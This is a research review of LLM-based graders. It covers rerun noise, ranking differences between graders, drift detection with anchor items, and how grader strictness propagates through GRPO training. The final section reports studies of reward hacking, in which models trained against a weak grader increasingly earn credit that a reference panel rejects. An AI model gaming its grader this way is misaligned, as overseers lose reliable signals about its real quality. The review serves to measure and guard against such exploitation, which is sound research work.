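In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. At the default temperature, an average of 13.6% of a grader's trials went against its own majority verdict. The two graders' majority verdicts agreed on 76% of the questions. Some of the apparent noise within each grader is probably order bias, because the order of the answers varied at random between trials. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but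 didn't remove it.

### Why the rankings barely move

Gemini's unstable verdicts made almost no difference to the final rankings. The same model came first, and the same models made up the top three and top five, in all ten runs on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. None of the four graders changed its overall verdict on whether a model beat the GPT-4 baseline.

A rough calculation shows why. If two runs disagree on 4.9% of verdicts, the variance of a single verdict is about half of that, or 0.025. Averaged over 500 prompts, and assuming that the flips are independent, a model's win rate would typically vary between runs by

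$$\sqrt{\frac{0.025}{500}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points. Choosing a different set of 500 prompts would typically move a win rate near 50% by about 2.2 points, three times as much.

Ayyagari's simulations support this. Ayyagari used them to test whether each model in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking was reliably ahead of the one just below it, allowing for the choice of prompts and the grader's noise. In six of the nine neighbouring pairs, the higher model was not reliably ahead. Removing the grader's noise from the simulation did not change that number, so adding prompts is usually a better first step towards a more precise leaderboard than adding reruns.

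The exception is when models are nearly tied. On Arena-Hard, the top three models as ranked by Sonnet 4.5 differed in at least 51% of the pairs of runs, and the top five as ranked by Sonnet 4.6 differed in 53%. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36%, because two models were almost tied for fifth place and a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them.

### Rerunning a grader and replacing it

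Ayyagari compares whole rankings with Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{same order} - \text{opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose one grader ranks four models P, Q, R, S and another ranks them P, R, Q, S. They agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only on Q and R, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the second grader ranked them S, R, Q, P, every pair would be reversed and τ would be −1. Ten models make 45 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers τ by about 0.04.

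| Arena-Hard rankings compared | τ | Reversed pairs out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of Haiku 4.5 (average) | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro (average) | 0.96 | 1 |
| Two runs of Sonnet 4.6 (average) | 0.92 | 2 |
| Two runs of Sonnet 4.5 (average) | 0.90 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 5 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 5 |
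| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 8 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 13 |

In every case, replacing the grader changed the ranking more than rerunning the same grader did. The comparisons between graders use each grader's combined results, which average out most of the rerun noise, so noise alone doesn't explain why their rankings differ.

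Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reversed about five pairs, while rerunning either version typically reversed two. The difference is clear on average but not for every pair of runs. The noisiest grader's two least similar runs had a τ of only 0.69, so a team that ran such a grader once before an upgrade and once after could easily mistake noise for an effect of the upgrade, or the reverse. Ayyagari had also planned to compare two Gemini Pro snapshots, but the platform retired the older one during the study.

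Graders from the same company didn't always produce similar rankings. The rankings from Gemini and Haiku were more alike than those from Sonnet 4.5 and either of the other Claude graders.

The low values of τ need a large caveat, because Ayyagari capped the models' answers at 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers. One grader might penalise an unfinished answer heavily while another judges what is there. On AlpacaEval, where the cap hardly mattered, τ between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 was 0.96, the same as between two runs of Gemini on Arena-Hard. Much of the disagreement between those two graders on Arena-Hard may therefore be about unfinished answers. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two benchmarks also have different prompts. It also can't be made for the lowest figure, 0.42, because Sonnet 4.6 never finished AlpacaEval.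 Generating the cut-off answers again with a higher limit would show how much of the disagreement is due to the cap.

Differences in strictness between graders were much larger than the noise. The average MT-Bench score was 9.58 under Gemini, 8.33 under Sonnet 4.5, 7.90 under Haiku and 7.64 under Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's scores for the same first-turn answer typically varied by about 0.1 between runs. A model trained to predict Gemini's scores would lose little accuracy to that noise, but its predictions could be almost two points too high if Sonnet 4.6 were the grader. Scores fell by 0.7 from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the same direction Sunkavalli found with Portuguese essays.

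### Fifteen expected results

Ayyagari also tested 15 claims that one model is better than another. The claims were expectations rather than published results, mostly based on how companies position their own models or on public leaderboards. Twelve of them held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every grader that tested them. Ayyagari concludes that graders from a second family overturn a third of the results that Gemini reproduces.

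That makes the effect of changing graders look larger than it is, because a claim that has to survive 30 or 40 runs has more chances to fail than one that has to survive ten. These are the four claims that Gemini supported every time and that failed elsewhere:

| Claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 beats Haiku 4.5 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
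| Claude Opus 4.5 beats Opus 4.1 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash beats Flash-Lite | 10/10 | 0/10 | 9/10 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Qwen3-235B | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

The first claim failed because of one run out of 40, which is noise. On the second, the Claude graders were close to evenly split. Haiku's reversal of the third disappears under one of two ways of adjusting for answer length. Only on the last did Gemini consistently disagree with all the Claude graders, and there it was judging its own answers and may have favoured them. But this was an Arena-Hard comparison, so the unfinished answers could also explain the disagreement.

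It is fairer to count only which model won most of a grader's runs. Counted this way, Gemini supports 13 of the 15 claims and all the graders together support 10, so changing the grader overturns three of 13. With so few claims, all chosen by Ayyagari, neither fraction is a good estimate of how often published comparisons would fail.

### A study where swapping graders mattered less

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) found that model rankings hardly depended on the grader. The researchers reworded problems from three benchmarks without changing the correct answers, then measured how often eight models went from right to wrong. One language model reworded the problems, a second checked that the correct answers had not changed, and a third graded the replies. When the researchers used different models in these roles, the ranking of the eight models from most to least fragile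 stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98.

Measured fragility did change. In the main setup, models got an average of 45.9% of problems right in the original wording but wrong in at least one new version. In the three alternative setups, the figure was 34.0–36.2%. Thakur and colleagues describe the shift of up to 11.9 points as within their confidence intervals, but those intervals are at most 4.4 points either way. The experiment also never changed the grader alone. Changing the checker and grader together moved the figure by 9.7 points, while changing only the model that wrote the new versions moved it by 1.7.

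The task probably explains much of the stability in the rankings. These graders were given the correct answer and only had to recognise that "twelve" and "12" are the same, whereas Ayyagari's graders had to decide which of two open-ended answers was better. The eight models were also far apart, with accuracies from 48% to 95% on school mathematics. Ayyagari's ten included near-ties, such as two Llama models with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval when Gemini was the grader.

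How Thakur and colleagues counted fragile problems may explain why the level still moved. Each problem had about 20 new versions, and it counted as fragile if the grader marked even one reply wrong. If a grader rejected 1% of correct replies at random, about 18% of the problems that a model always answered correctly would count as fragile. A tiny difference between graders can therefore greatly change the number of fragile problems while affecting every model in much the same way. The researchers didn't check any of the graders against people, so the right level is unknown.

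### Has the grader changed, or the system it grades?

Companies also use graders to monitor live products. If the average score falls, the product may have got worse, or the provider may have changed the grader without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell these causes apart. Like Zhang and Yang's audit, the method uses anchors, but it runs continuously instead of before a planned switch.

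The system uses a cheap grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to score every answer, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs eight times as much per call, to score a random 30%. The monitor treats Flash-Lite's scores as predictions and uses Pro's scores to correct them. It tracks each attribute and topic separately, because a decline in the helpfulness of creative writing, for example, could go unnoticed in an overall average.

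This part raises an alarm when scores fall, but it treats the strong grader as correct. Li therefore adds 200 anchor items with fixed human scores. After every five ordinary items, the strong grader rescores one randomly chosen anchor. A decline in the product can't affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores means the grader has changed.

#### A test that allows constant checking

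A standard significance test with a 5% error rate is valid only for a single planned check. If a team repeats it after every new score and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm grows with each check. Li tried this on simulated streams in which nothing had changed, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of them.

The alternative works like a series of bets. A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the grader has become stricter. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, let $y$ be the grader's score for an anchor and $h$ the human score. The test rescales the gap between them to $g = (y - h + 1)/2$, and $q_0$ is the average of $g$ before monitoring began. After each anchor, the bettor's money is multiplied by

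$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier anchors. If the grader hasn't changed, $g$ averages $q_0$ and $e$ averages 1, so the game is fair and the bettor can't expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality says that in a fair game the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 100 is at most 1%, however long the game lasts and however often anyone checks.

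The test runs ten such games at once, two for each of the five HelpSteer2 attributes. One is for a stricter grader and the other for a more lenient one. The test raises an alarm when any game reaches 100, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

Suppose $q_0$ is 0.5 and the grader becomes 0.2 points stricter, which lowers $g$ to 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, each anchor multiplies the money in the stricter game by 1.1, so the money passes 100 after 49 anchors, or about 245 ordinary items. Real scores vary from one anchor to the next, but the test also adjusts its bets as it learns.

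When both alarms go off, the method attributes the main alarm to the grader if the anchor alarm came first or followed it within a set waiting period. Otherwise, it attributes the main alarm to the product.

#### Injected changes

Li tested this with saved scores for 1,498 HelpSteer2 answers and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items and changed after item 300. One change replaced the strong grader with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was up to 0.07 points more lenient. Another kept the same model but used a stricter prompt that told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered scores by up to 0.15 points for the HelpSteer2 answers and 0.23 for the summaries. To simulate a worse product, Li inserted answers that the strong grader had scored low but the cheap grader had scored high.

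| What changed | Correct result | HelpSteer2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No alarm | 58/60 | 58/60 |
| Product | Blames product | 41/60 | 56/60 |
| Grader version | Blames grader | 60/60 | 50/60 |
| Grader prompt | Blames grader | 57/60 | 60/60 |
| Grader prompt and product | Blames grader | 53/60 | 60/60 |

The results for the stricter prompt use a waiting period of 300 items. With a period of 50, the method wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 of the 120 HelpSteer2 streams with a changed prompt, compared with 10 at 300. The longer period did not reduce accuracy here, but it delays when the team can trust an alarm about the product.

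The perfect record on the change of grader version for HelpSteer2 is less impressive than it looks, because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores. The new version is more lenient and can't make the product look worse, so there was little risk of blaming the product instead of the grader. Detecting the change also took a median of 498 items. The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers the product's scores.

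In the last row of the table, "blames grader" counts as correct even though the product had also got worse. Li scores it this way because a changed grader can't be trusted to judge the product. But a team would still need to recalibrate the grader and check the product again, or it would miss a real decline.

With too few anchors, the method can mistake a change in the grader for a change in the product. Li tested a simulated drop of 0.25 in the grader's scores, using 50 anchors and scoring one only every 20 items. The main monitor raised its alarm well before the anchor test did, and the method attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams where only the grader had changed. With 200 anchors and one scored every five items, it never made this error. That setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong grader score everything. A version that costs 21% as much as full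 scoring by the strong grader misses most declines in the product.

If people's idea of a good answer changes, the anchors' old human scores no longer describe what the team wants. Because the anchor test combines all topics, it is also slow to detect a change in the grader that affects only one topic, such as programming.

The simulations leave out the rerun noise that Ayyagari measured. Each grader had one saved score per item, so an unchanged grader always gave an anchor the same score, and Li could treat $q_0$ as exact. A live grader's scores vary between runs, so a $q_0$ based on a single pass would be slightly wrong. That would make the game slightly unfair, and over a long enough period the test could raise an alarm about a grader that hadn't changed. Scoring the anchors several times at the start and averaging would reduce this error, which matters more for a grader like Sonnet 4.5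 than for one like Haiku.

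## Which differences between graders reach the trained model?

GPT-5.5 gave research proposals lower scores than GPT-5.4 did, but a model trained on GPT-5.5's scores wouldn't necessarily turn out differently. As in the rental-contract example, uniform strictness doesn't affect a training method that compares rollouts with each other. One such method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and SEE uses for its reinforcement learning phase.

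### From scores to advantages

The rollouts for one prompt form a group, often of 8 or 16. GRPO computes the advantage of each rollout $i$ from its reward $r_i$, the group's mean reward $\bar{r}$ and the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero. The table shows what happens to four rollouts, A to D, when the grader changes.

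| Change in the grader | Scores for A, B, C, D | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Every score drops by 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Every score halves | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| B and C swap scores | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | −1.34, +0.45, −0.45, +1.34 |
| Every score except the best halves | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 | −0.93, −0.56, −0.19, +1.67 |
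| All scores become equal | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Lowering every score by 0.1 also lowers the mean by 0.1, so the differences from the mean stay the same. Halving every score halves both those differences and the standard deviation, so dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives the same result as before. *Shop-R1* (2025) gives the general proof. *SetGRPO* (2026) describes a check on saved groups of answers, in which shifting or rescaling all the rewards changed the training signal only by rounding error.

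Two graders can rank answers in the same order and still train the model differently. In the fifth row, the order is unchanged, but answer C falls below the mean, so training now discourages it instead of encouraging it. The proof in *Shop-R1* assumes that any change that preserves the order is a shift plus a rescaling. That is true if there are only two possible rewards, such as pass and fail, but not for finer scores.

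### Origin, order and resolution changes

Zhang and Yang didn't train any models on their graders' scores, so the effects of their three kinds of change on training are deduced from the formula. Shifting the origin or stretching the scale should make no difference to GRPO, while changing the order should alter which answers the model learns to prefer. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. To the extent that this was a simple stretch, it would cancel out in training.

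Because each group has its own mean, a shift in scores cancels out if it is uniform within each group. A new grader could be harsher on tax advice and gentler on poems, and the model would still learn the same things. But a grader that scores long answers lower would change the training, because answers to the same prompt vary in length. We can't tell from Zhang and Yang's figures how common such differences within a group are, because they compared scores for different proposals rather than for several answers to one prompt.

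A grader that distinguishes less finely between rollouts gives a weaker training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this loss of resolution by the share of rollout pairs within a group that have the same reward and the share of groups in which every reward is the same. In its example, six of eight rollouts score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. The top six each get an advantage of +0.47, the next gets −0.28 and the last gets −2.56. The model mostly learns to avoid the worst rollout and learns nothing about which of the top six is best.

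Near-ties cause a different problem, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a tiny difference into a large advantage. *ViRA* (2026) shows that when all but one of $N$ rollouts have the same reward and the last is slightly lower, the last gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{N-1}$, however small the gap. In a group of 12 that is −3.32, while a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1. A small difference caused by grader noise could therefore affect training more than a real mistake does. *ViRA* instead divides by one number for the whole batch, which keeps small differences small. But a grader that spreads its scores more widely on some prompts would then give those prompts more influence.

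Mistral-Small 3.2, which gave 93% of proposals the same score, would have both problems as a training grader. If each rollout had an independent 93% chance of getting the usual score, all the rollouts would tie in 56% of groups of eight, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. In another 34% of groups, exactly one rollout would have a different score, and its advantage would be about +2.6 or −2.6. Much of the training would depend on these isolated scores, whether or not they reflected real differences in quality.

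Strictness can also reduce resolution if the grader only passes or fails each answer. When each rollout passes with probability $p$, *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of $N$ contains both passes and failures as

$$m = 1 - (1-p)^N - p^N$$

A group of rollouts has nonzero advantages only if the grader passes some of them and fails others. With eight rollouts per group and a pass rate of 50%, 99% of groups meet this condition. If a stricter grader passed only 5% of the same answers, 34% of groups would meet it.

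### When a uniform shift doesn't cancel

A shift can't be uniform if it would push some scores past the end of the scale. If the scores in the first example dropped by 0.3 but couldn't go below 0, they would become 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Rollout A would lose less than the others, and its advantage would be −1.17 instead of −1.34.

Developers often add other rewards to the grader's score, such as a bonus for short answers. Adding a constant to every grader score still has no effect, but rescaling the scores can change which answer gets the higher total. Suppose one answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.25 for brevity, and another gets 0.6 and 0.4. The first wins by 1.05 to 1.00. If a new grader halves both quality scores, the second wins by 0.70 to 0.65. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that such reversals are possible and proposes computing a separate advantage for each reward, then adding the advantages.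 Rescaling one reward then has no effect.

If the reward isn't a simple sum, even a uniform shift in a grader's scores can change the result. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rewards answers for both recall and precision. Recall is the weighted share of rubric criteria that the answer meets, and precision is the share of its sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. A program combines the two with a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. In this made-up example, recall and precision have equal weight, and grader B scores every answer's precision 0.2 higher than grader A does.

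| | Recall | Precision, grader A | Reward, grader A | Precision, grader B | Reward, grader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Answer 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.7 | 0.51 |

Training with A would favour the second answer, and training with B would favour the first, even though B differs only in being more lenient about precision.

### Similar answers, different self-scores

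SEE's reward is the sum of a quality term and a calibration term. A uniformly stricter grader lowers the quality term by the same amount for every rollout, so the change cancels. It doesn't cancel in the calibration term, which depends on the gap between the grader's score and the model's self-score. In the next example, grader B is two points stricter than grader A, and each response has the same score on all five attributes.

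| | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-score | 7 | 4 |
| Grader A's score | 7 | 6 |
| Quality term + calibration term | 0.544 + 0.300 | 0.467 + 0.181 |
| Reward under A | 0.844 | 0.648 |
| Grader B's score | 5 | 4 |
| Quality term + calibration term | 0.389 + 0.181 | 0.311 + 0.300 |
| Reward under B | 0.570 | 0.611 |

Rollout 1 scores 0.078 higher than rollout 2 on quality under both graders. But its self-score matches grader A's score exactly and is two points higher than grader B's, while rollout 2's self-score matches grader B's exactly. Over many rollouts, training with B would teach the model to give itself lower scores.

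The change also affects the answers at first. Zhang and colleagues apply GRPO to the whole response, so each advantage affects both the answer and the self-scores that follow it. Under B, training would reinforce rollout 2's worse answer because it came with more accurate self-scores. This side effect should shrink as the model's self-scores adjust to the new grader.

SEE's distillation phase trains the model to write the grader's raw scores after its answer, so differences between graders don't cancel out. If the grader is two points stricter, the targets are two points lower. A uniformly stricter grader should therefore produce a model that writes similar answers but gives them lower self-scores. No one has tested this prediction, since GPT-5.4 was SEE's only training grader. A replacement such as GPT-5.5 wouldn't be stricter by exactly the same amount on every answer, so the trained model's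 answers would probably change somewhat too.

In the extreme case where a grader gave every answer a 6 on every attribute, the quality term would be the same for all well-formed rollouts, so differences between their rewards would come entirely from the calibration term. The model would learn to rate itself 6 every time and become perfectly calibrated without learning anything about what makes an answer good.

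### Choosing a training grader

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, took the cancellation into account when they chose a grader. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs for Olympiad-level math problems, using GRPO and rubrics that award up to 7 points. To compare graders, they subtracted each grader's mean score for a problem from its score for each proof, then measured how far the resulting scores were from those of a reference.

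Suppose the reference grader gives three proofs 6, 4 and 2, and a candidate grader gives them 4, 2 and 0. Subtracting each grader's mean turns both sets of scores into +2, 0 and −2, so the candidate has no error despite being two points stricter. A candidate that gave 5, 4 and 3 would have an average error of 0.67. This error comes entirely from the difference in scale, which wouldn't affect training with standard GRPO because it also divides the scores by their standard deviation.

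Qu and colleagues first compared five grading prompts on 438 proofs with human scores, using OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. A prompt that demanded strict adherence to the rubric had the lowest average error, 1.21 points, and the worst prompt had an error of 1.57. They then compared models and settings on proofs for 60 of their training problems, with Gemini 3 Pro's scores as the reference. The error was 1.19 for GPT-OSS-20B with medium reasoning effort, 1.17 with high effort, and 1.16 for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a reference proof made all three slightly worse. The prompt therefore mattered much more than the model, and they chose GPT-OSS-20B with medium effort because it was cheaper and faster.

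It is hard to tell how good an error of 1.19 is, because Qu and colleagues don't report the error of a grader that gives every proof of a problem Gemini's mean score for that problem. They also didn't train models with the other graders, so the comparison shows that the graders give similar signals but not whether they would produce similar models.

The grader also affected which problems were used in training. GPT-OSS-20B scored the starting model's 128 attempts at each problem, and the researchers used the results to estimate difficulty. They removed problems that the starting model solved at least 70% of the time or never solved. With a stricter grader, they would have kept some of the easy problems they removed and removed some of the hard ones they kept. Strictness can therefore affect the trained model through the choice of problems, even if it cancels within every group.

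Ryu and colleagues compared five candidate graders for their precision-and-recall reward. Each judged 40 answers to medical questions, and the researchers correlated its verdicts with the majority verdicts of a reference panel of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

| Correlation with the panel | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4.1 Mini | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
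| Criteria met | 0.591 | 0.606 | 0.639 | 0.735 | 0.719 |
| Overall preference | 0.796 | 0.825 | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| Necessity | 0.348 | 0.563 | 0.447 | 0.575 | 0.534 |
| Factual correctness | 0.350 | 0.677 | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.703 |
| Necessity threshold | 0.679 | 0.688 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.760 |
| Average | 0.553 | 0.672 | 0.644 | 0.696 | 0.714 |

They chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for its average of 0.714. Its lead over the larger Qwen3.5 model comes almost entirely from factual correctness, and it did slightly worse on three of the other four judgements. With only 40 answers, the small differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-OSS-20B almost matched GPT-OSS-120B on proofs but was clearly behind it here, so a grader that works well for one task may be a poor choice for another.

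None of the candidates agreed closely with the panel on which sentences were necessary. Ryu and colleagues therefore have the grader match sentences to rubric criteria instead of asking it directly whether each sentence is necessary. A program gives each sentence credit for the criteria it addresses, dividing the credit when several sentences address the same criterion. The grader then sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary.

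Correlation, like GRPO, is unaffected by an overall shift or rescaling of the scores, but unlike GRPO it is affected by shifts that differ between prompts. The 40 answers were a random sample from a dataset of thousands of prompts, so probably few, if any, answered the same question. A grader could score well on this test by recognising that answers to easy questions are usually better, which doesn't help in GRPO. The test in QED-Nano, with several answers per problem, is closer to training.

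### Training the same model with three graders

The most direct evidence comes from *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same model with three different graders, keeping the prompts, rubrics and training settings the same. The starting model was Qwen2.5-32B, already fine-tuned on example answers. Each run used GRPO with rubric-based rewards on 8,000 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then evaluated the resulting models on two parts of Arena-Hard and on PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark.

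| Training grader | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

All three trained models beat the starting model on every benchmark and finished within 2 points of each other. Zhang, Feng and colleagues conclude that the graders produce comparable models, and that a grader's reliability in applying the rubric matters more than its general ability.

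Two of the graders differ sharply in strictness. On 100 rubric verdicts that people also checked, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected 18 and wrongly accepted one, while Qwen3-235B wrongly accepted 16 and wrongly rejected one. The models trained with these graders were still similar, as we would expect if most of the difference in strictness cancels. This supports that explanation only indirectly, because the errors affect individual criteria and may not lower every rollout's score equally.

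One difference that did reach the trained model was Sonnet 4.6's preference for longer answers. It rewarded them although the grading prompt described length as irrelevant, and more of the resulting model's answers hit the maximum length. A strict grader might favour long answers because they are more likely to state every required point explicitly, but the researchers didn't test this. A preference for length doesn't cancel in GRPO, because it gives longer rollouts higher scores than shorter ones in the same group.

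Qwen3-235B also produced slightly fewer groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed. Distinguishing between rollouts in more groups gave no clear benefit, since the model trained with the smaller Qwen3-32B as the grader did better on two of the three benchmarks.

The design can't show that the graders are equivalent. The researchers report no repeat runs, so it's unclear how much of a 1- or 2-point difference is due to chance. Such differences are also fairly large compared with the gains from training, which on the hard prompts were 3.3 points with Qwen3-32B as the grader and 1.8 with Sonnet 4.6.

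Sonnet 4.6 was both a training grader and the only evaluator, so it could have favoured the model trained on its own verdicts. That model came last on both parts of Arena-Hard and tied for last on PLawBench, but its cut-off answers could have hidden an advantage. A second evaluator could have helped to check this.

The evaluator affected the reported scores much more than the training grader did. In the original experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the starting model 54.0 on PLawBench and the model trained with Qwen3-235B 62.8. After Sonnet 4 was retired, the researchers repeated the evaluation with Sonnet 4.6, which gave the two models 37.1 and 41.3. The measured gain from training fell from 8.9 points to 4.2.

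QUBRIC's rubrics also leave graders relatively little room to disagree. A typical criterion is that the answer explains that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding, so the grader only has to look for that explanation. A vaguer criterion, such as that the explanation is scientifically accurate, would require the grader to know the science. Four graders' average agreement with Sonnet 4, measured by Cohen's κ (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.72 on the concrete criteria and 0.61 on the vaguer ones, though there were only 59 vaguer criteria. The result may not apply to graders that give an overall score for helpfulness, as GPT-5.4 does in SEE.

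Qwen3-235B wrote the rubrics for all three runs, and the researchers had already selected prompts on which the starting model met 20–50% of the criteria. The experiment therefore excludes any effect a grader might have through the choice of prompts or the wording of the rubrics. Each run also lasted only 60 steps, roughly one pass through the prompts, so the models had little time to learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with two kinds of small grader all eventually earned high rewards from their own graders, but a stronger grader rated the models trained with one kind far lower.

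## When does training exploit the errors of its grader?

A model in training can raise its reward by fooling the grader instead of writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Training with the three graders in QUBRIC produced similar models, but those runs lasted only 60 steps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models for about 475 steps and found that the choice of grader made a large difference.

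Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. Each question had its own rubric. In each domain, one run used OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, and the other used the stronger open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings matched, so any difference between a domain's two runs comes from the grader or from chance. The researchers could afford only one run of each kind.

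### Counting wrong credit

When the training grader's scores go up, the answers may have improved, the grader may be making more mistakes, or both. To tell these apart, the researchers had a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel did not affect the rewards.

Every 25 steps, they looked at 300 test questions per domain and picked out the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

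$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Here is a made-up example with five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Credited 25 steps ago | Credited now | Panel members who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| B | 4 | No | Yes | 3 |
| C | 3 | No | Yes | 1 |
| D | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
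| E | 2 | No | No | 0 |

B, C and D are new credits, with a total weight of 10. Only D counts as wrong, so the exploitation rate is 30%. Two of the three panel members reject C, but a credit counts as wrong only if all three reject it. If a majority were enough, the rate would be 60%.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because of this strict rule, but that is true only if the panel itself isn't too strict. On the other hand, OpenAI made both GPT-5.4 and the two training graders. If GPT-5.4 shares some of the graders' mistakes, it will accept some wrong credits, and those won't be counted.

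### A weak grader and a strong one

The first two rows of the table show how the graders' verdicts on the starting model's answers compared with the panel's majority verdicts before training.

| | GPT-4o-mini, medicine | GPT-4o-mini, science | GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | GPT-OSS-120B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly accepted | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
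| Exploitation rate during training | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% | 15–21% | 19–28% |

The exploitation rate rose during training when GPT-4o-mini was the grader, and by the end the panel unanimously rejected most of the new credit. The rate showed no upward trend with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, although a sizeable share of the new credit was still wrong.

Much of the initial 39% is probably ordinary grading error. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about 10% of all medical criteria, and the panel judged that the starting model's answers met only about 29% of them. Roughly a third of GPT-4o-mini's credits were therefore already wrong. The rise from 39% to 65% is the evidence that training exploited the grader's errors.

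The rate may have risen without the model getting any better at fooling the grader. A model that has run out of real improvements will keep gaining and losing credit on borderline criteria as its answers vary, and a careless grader misjudges many of those criteria. In either case, most of the extra reward late in training was for things the panel didn't find in the answers.

Training with the weak grader still improved the answers somewhat. In medicine, the panel's score for the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising throughout, so the training reward alone would not have shown the decline.

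The medical models' scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, followed a similar pattern.

| HealthBench score | Start | Step 200 | Step 350 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.293 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
| Trained with GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

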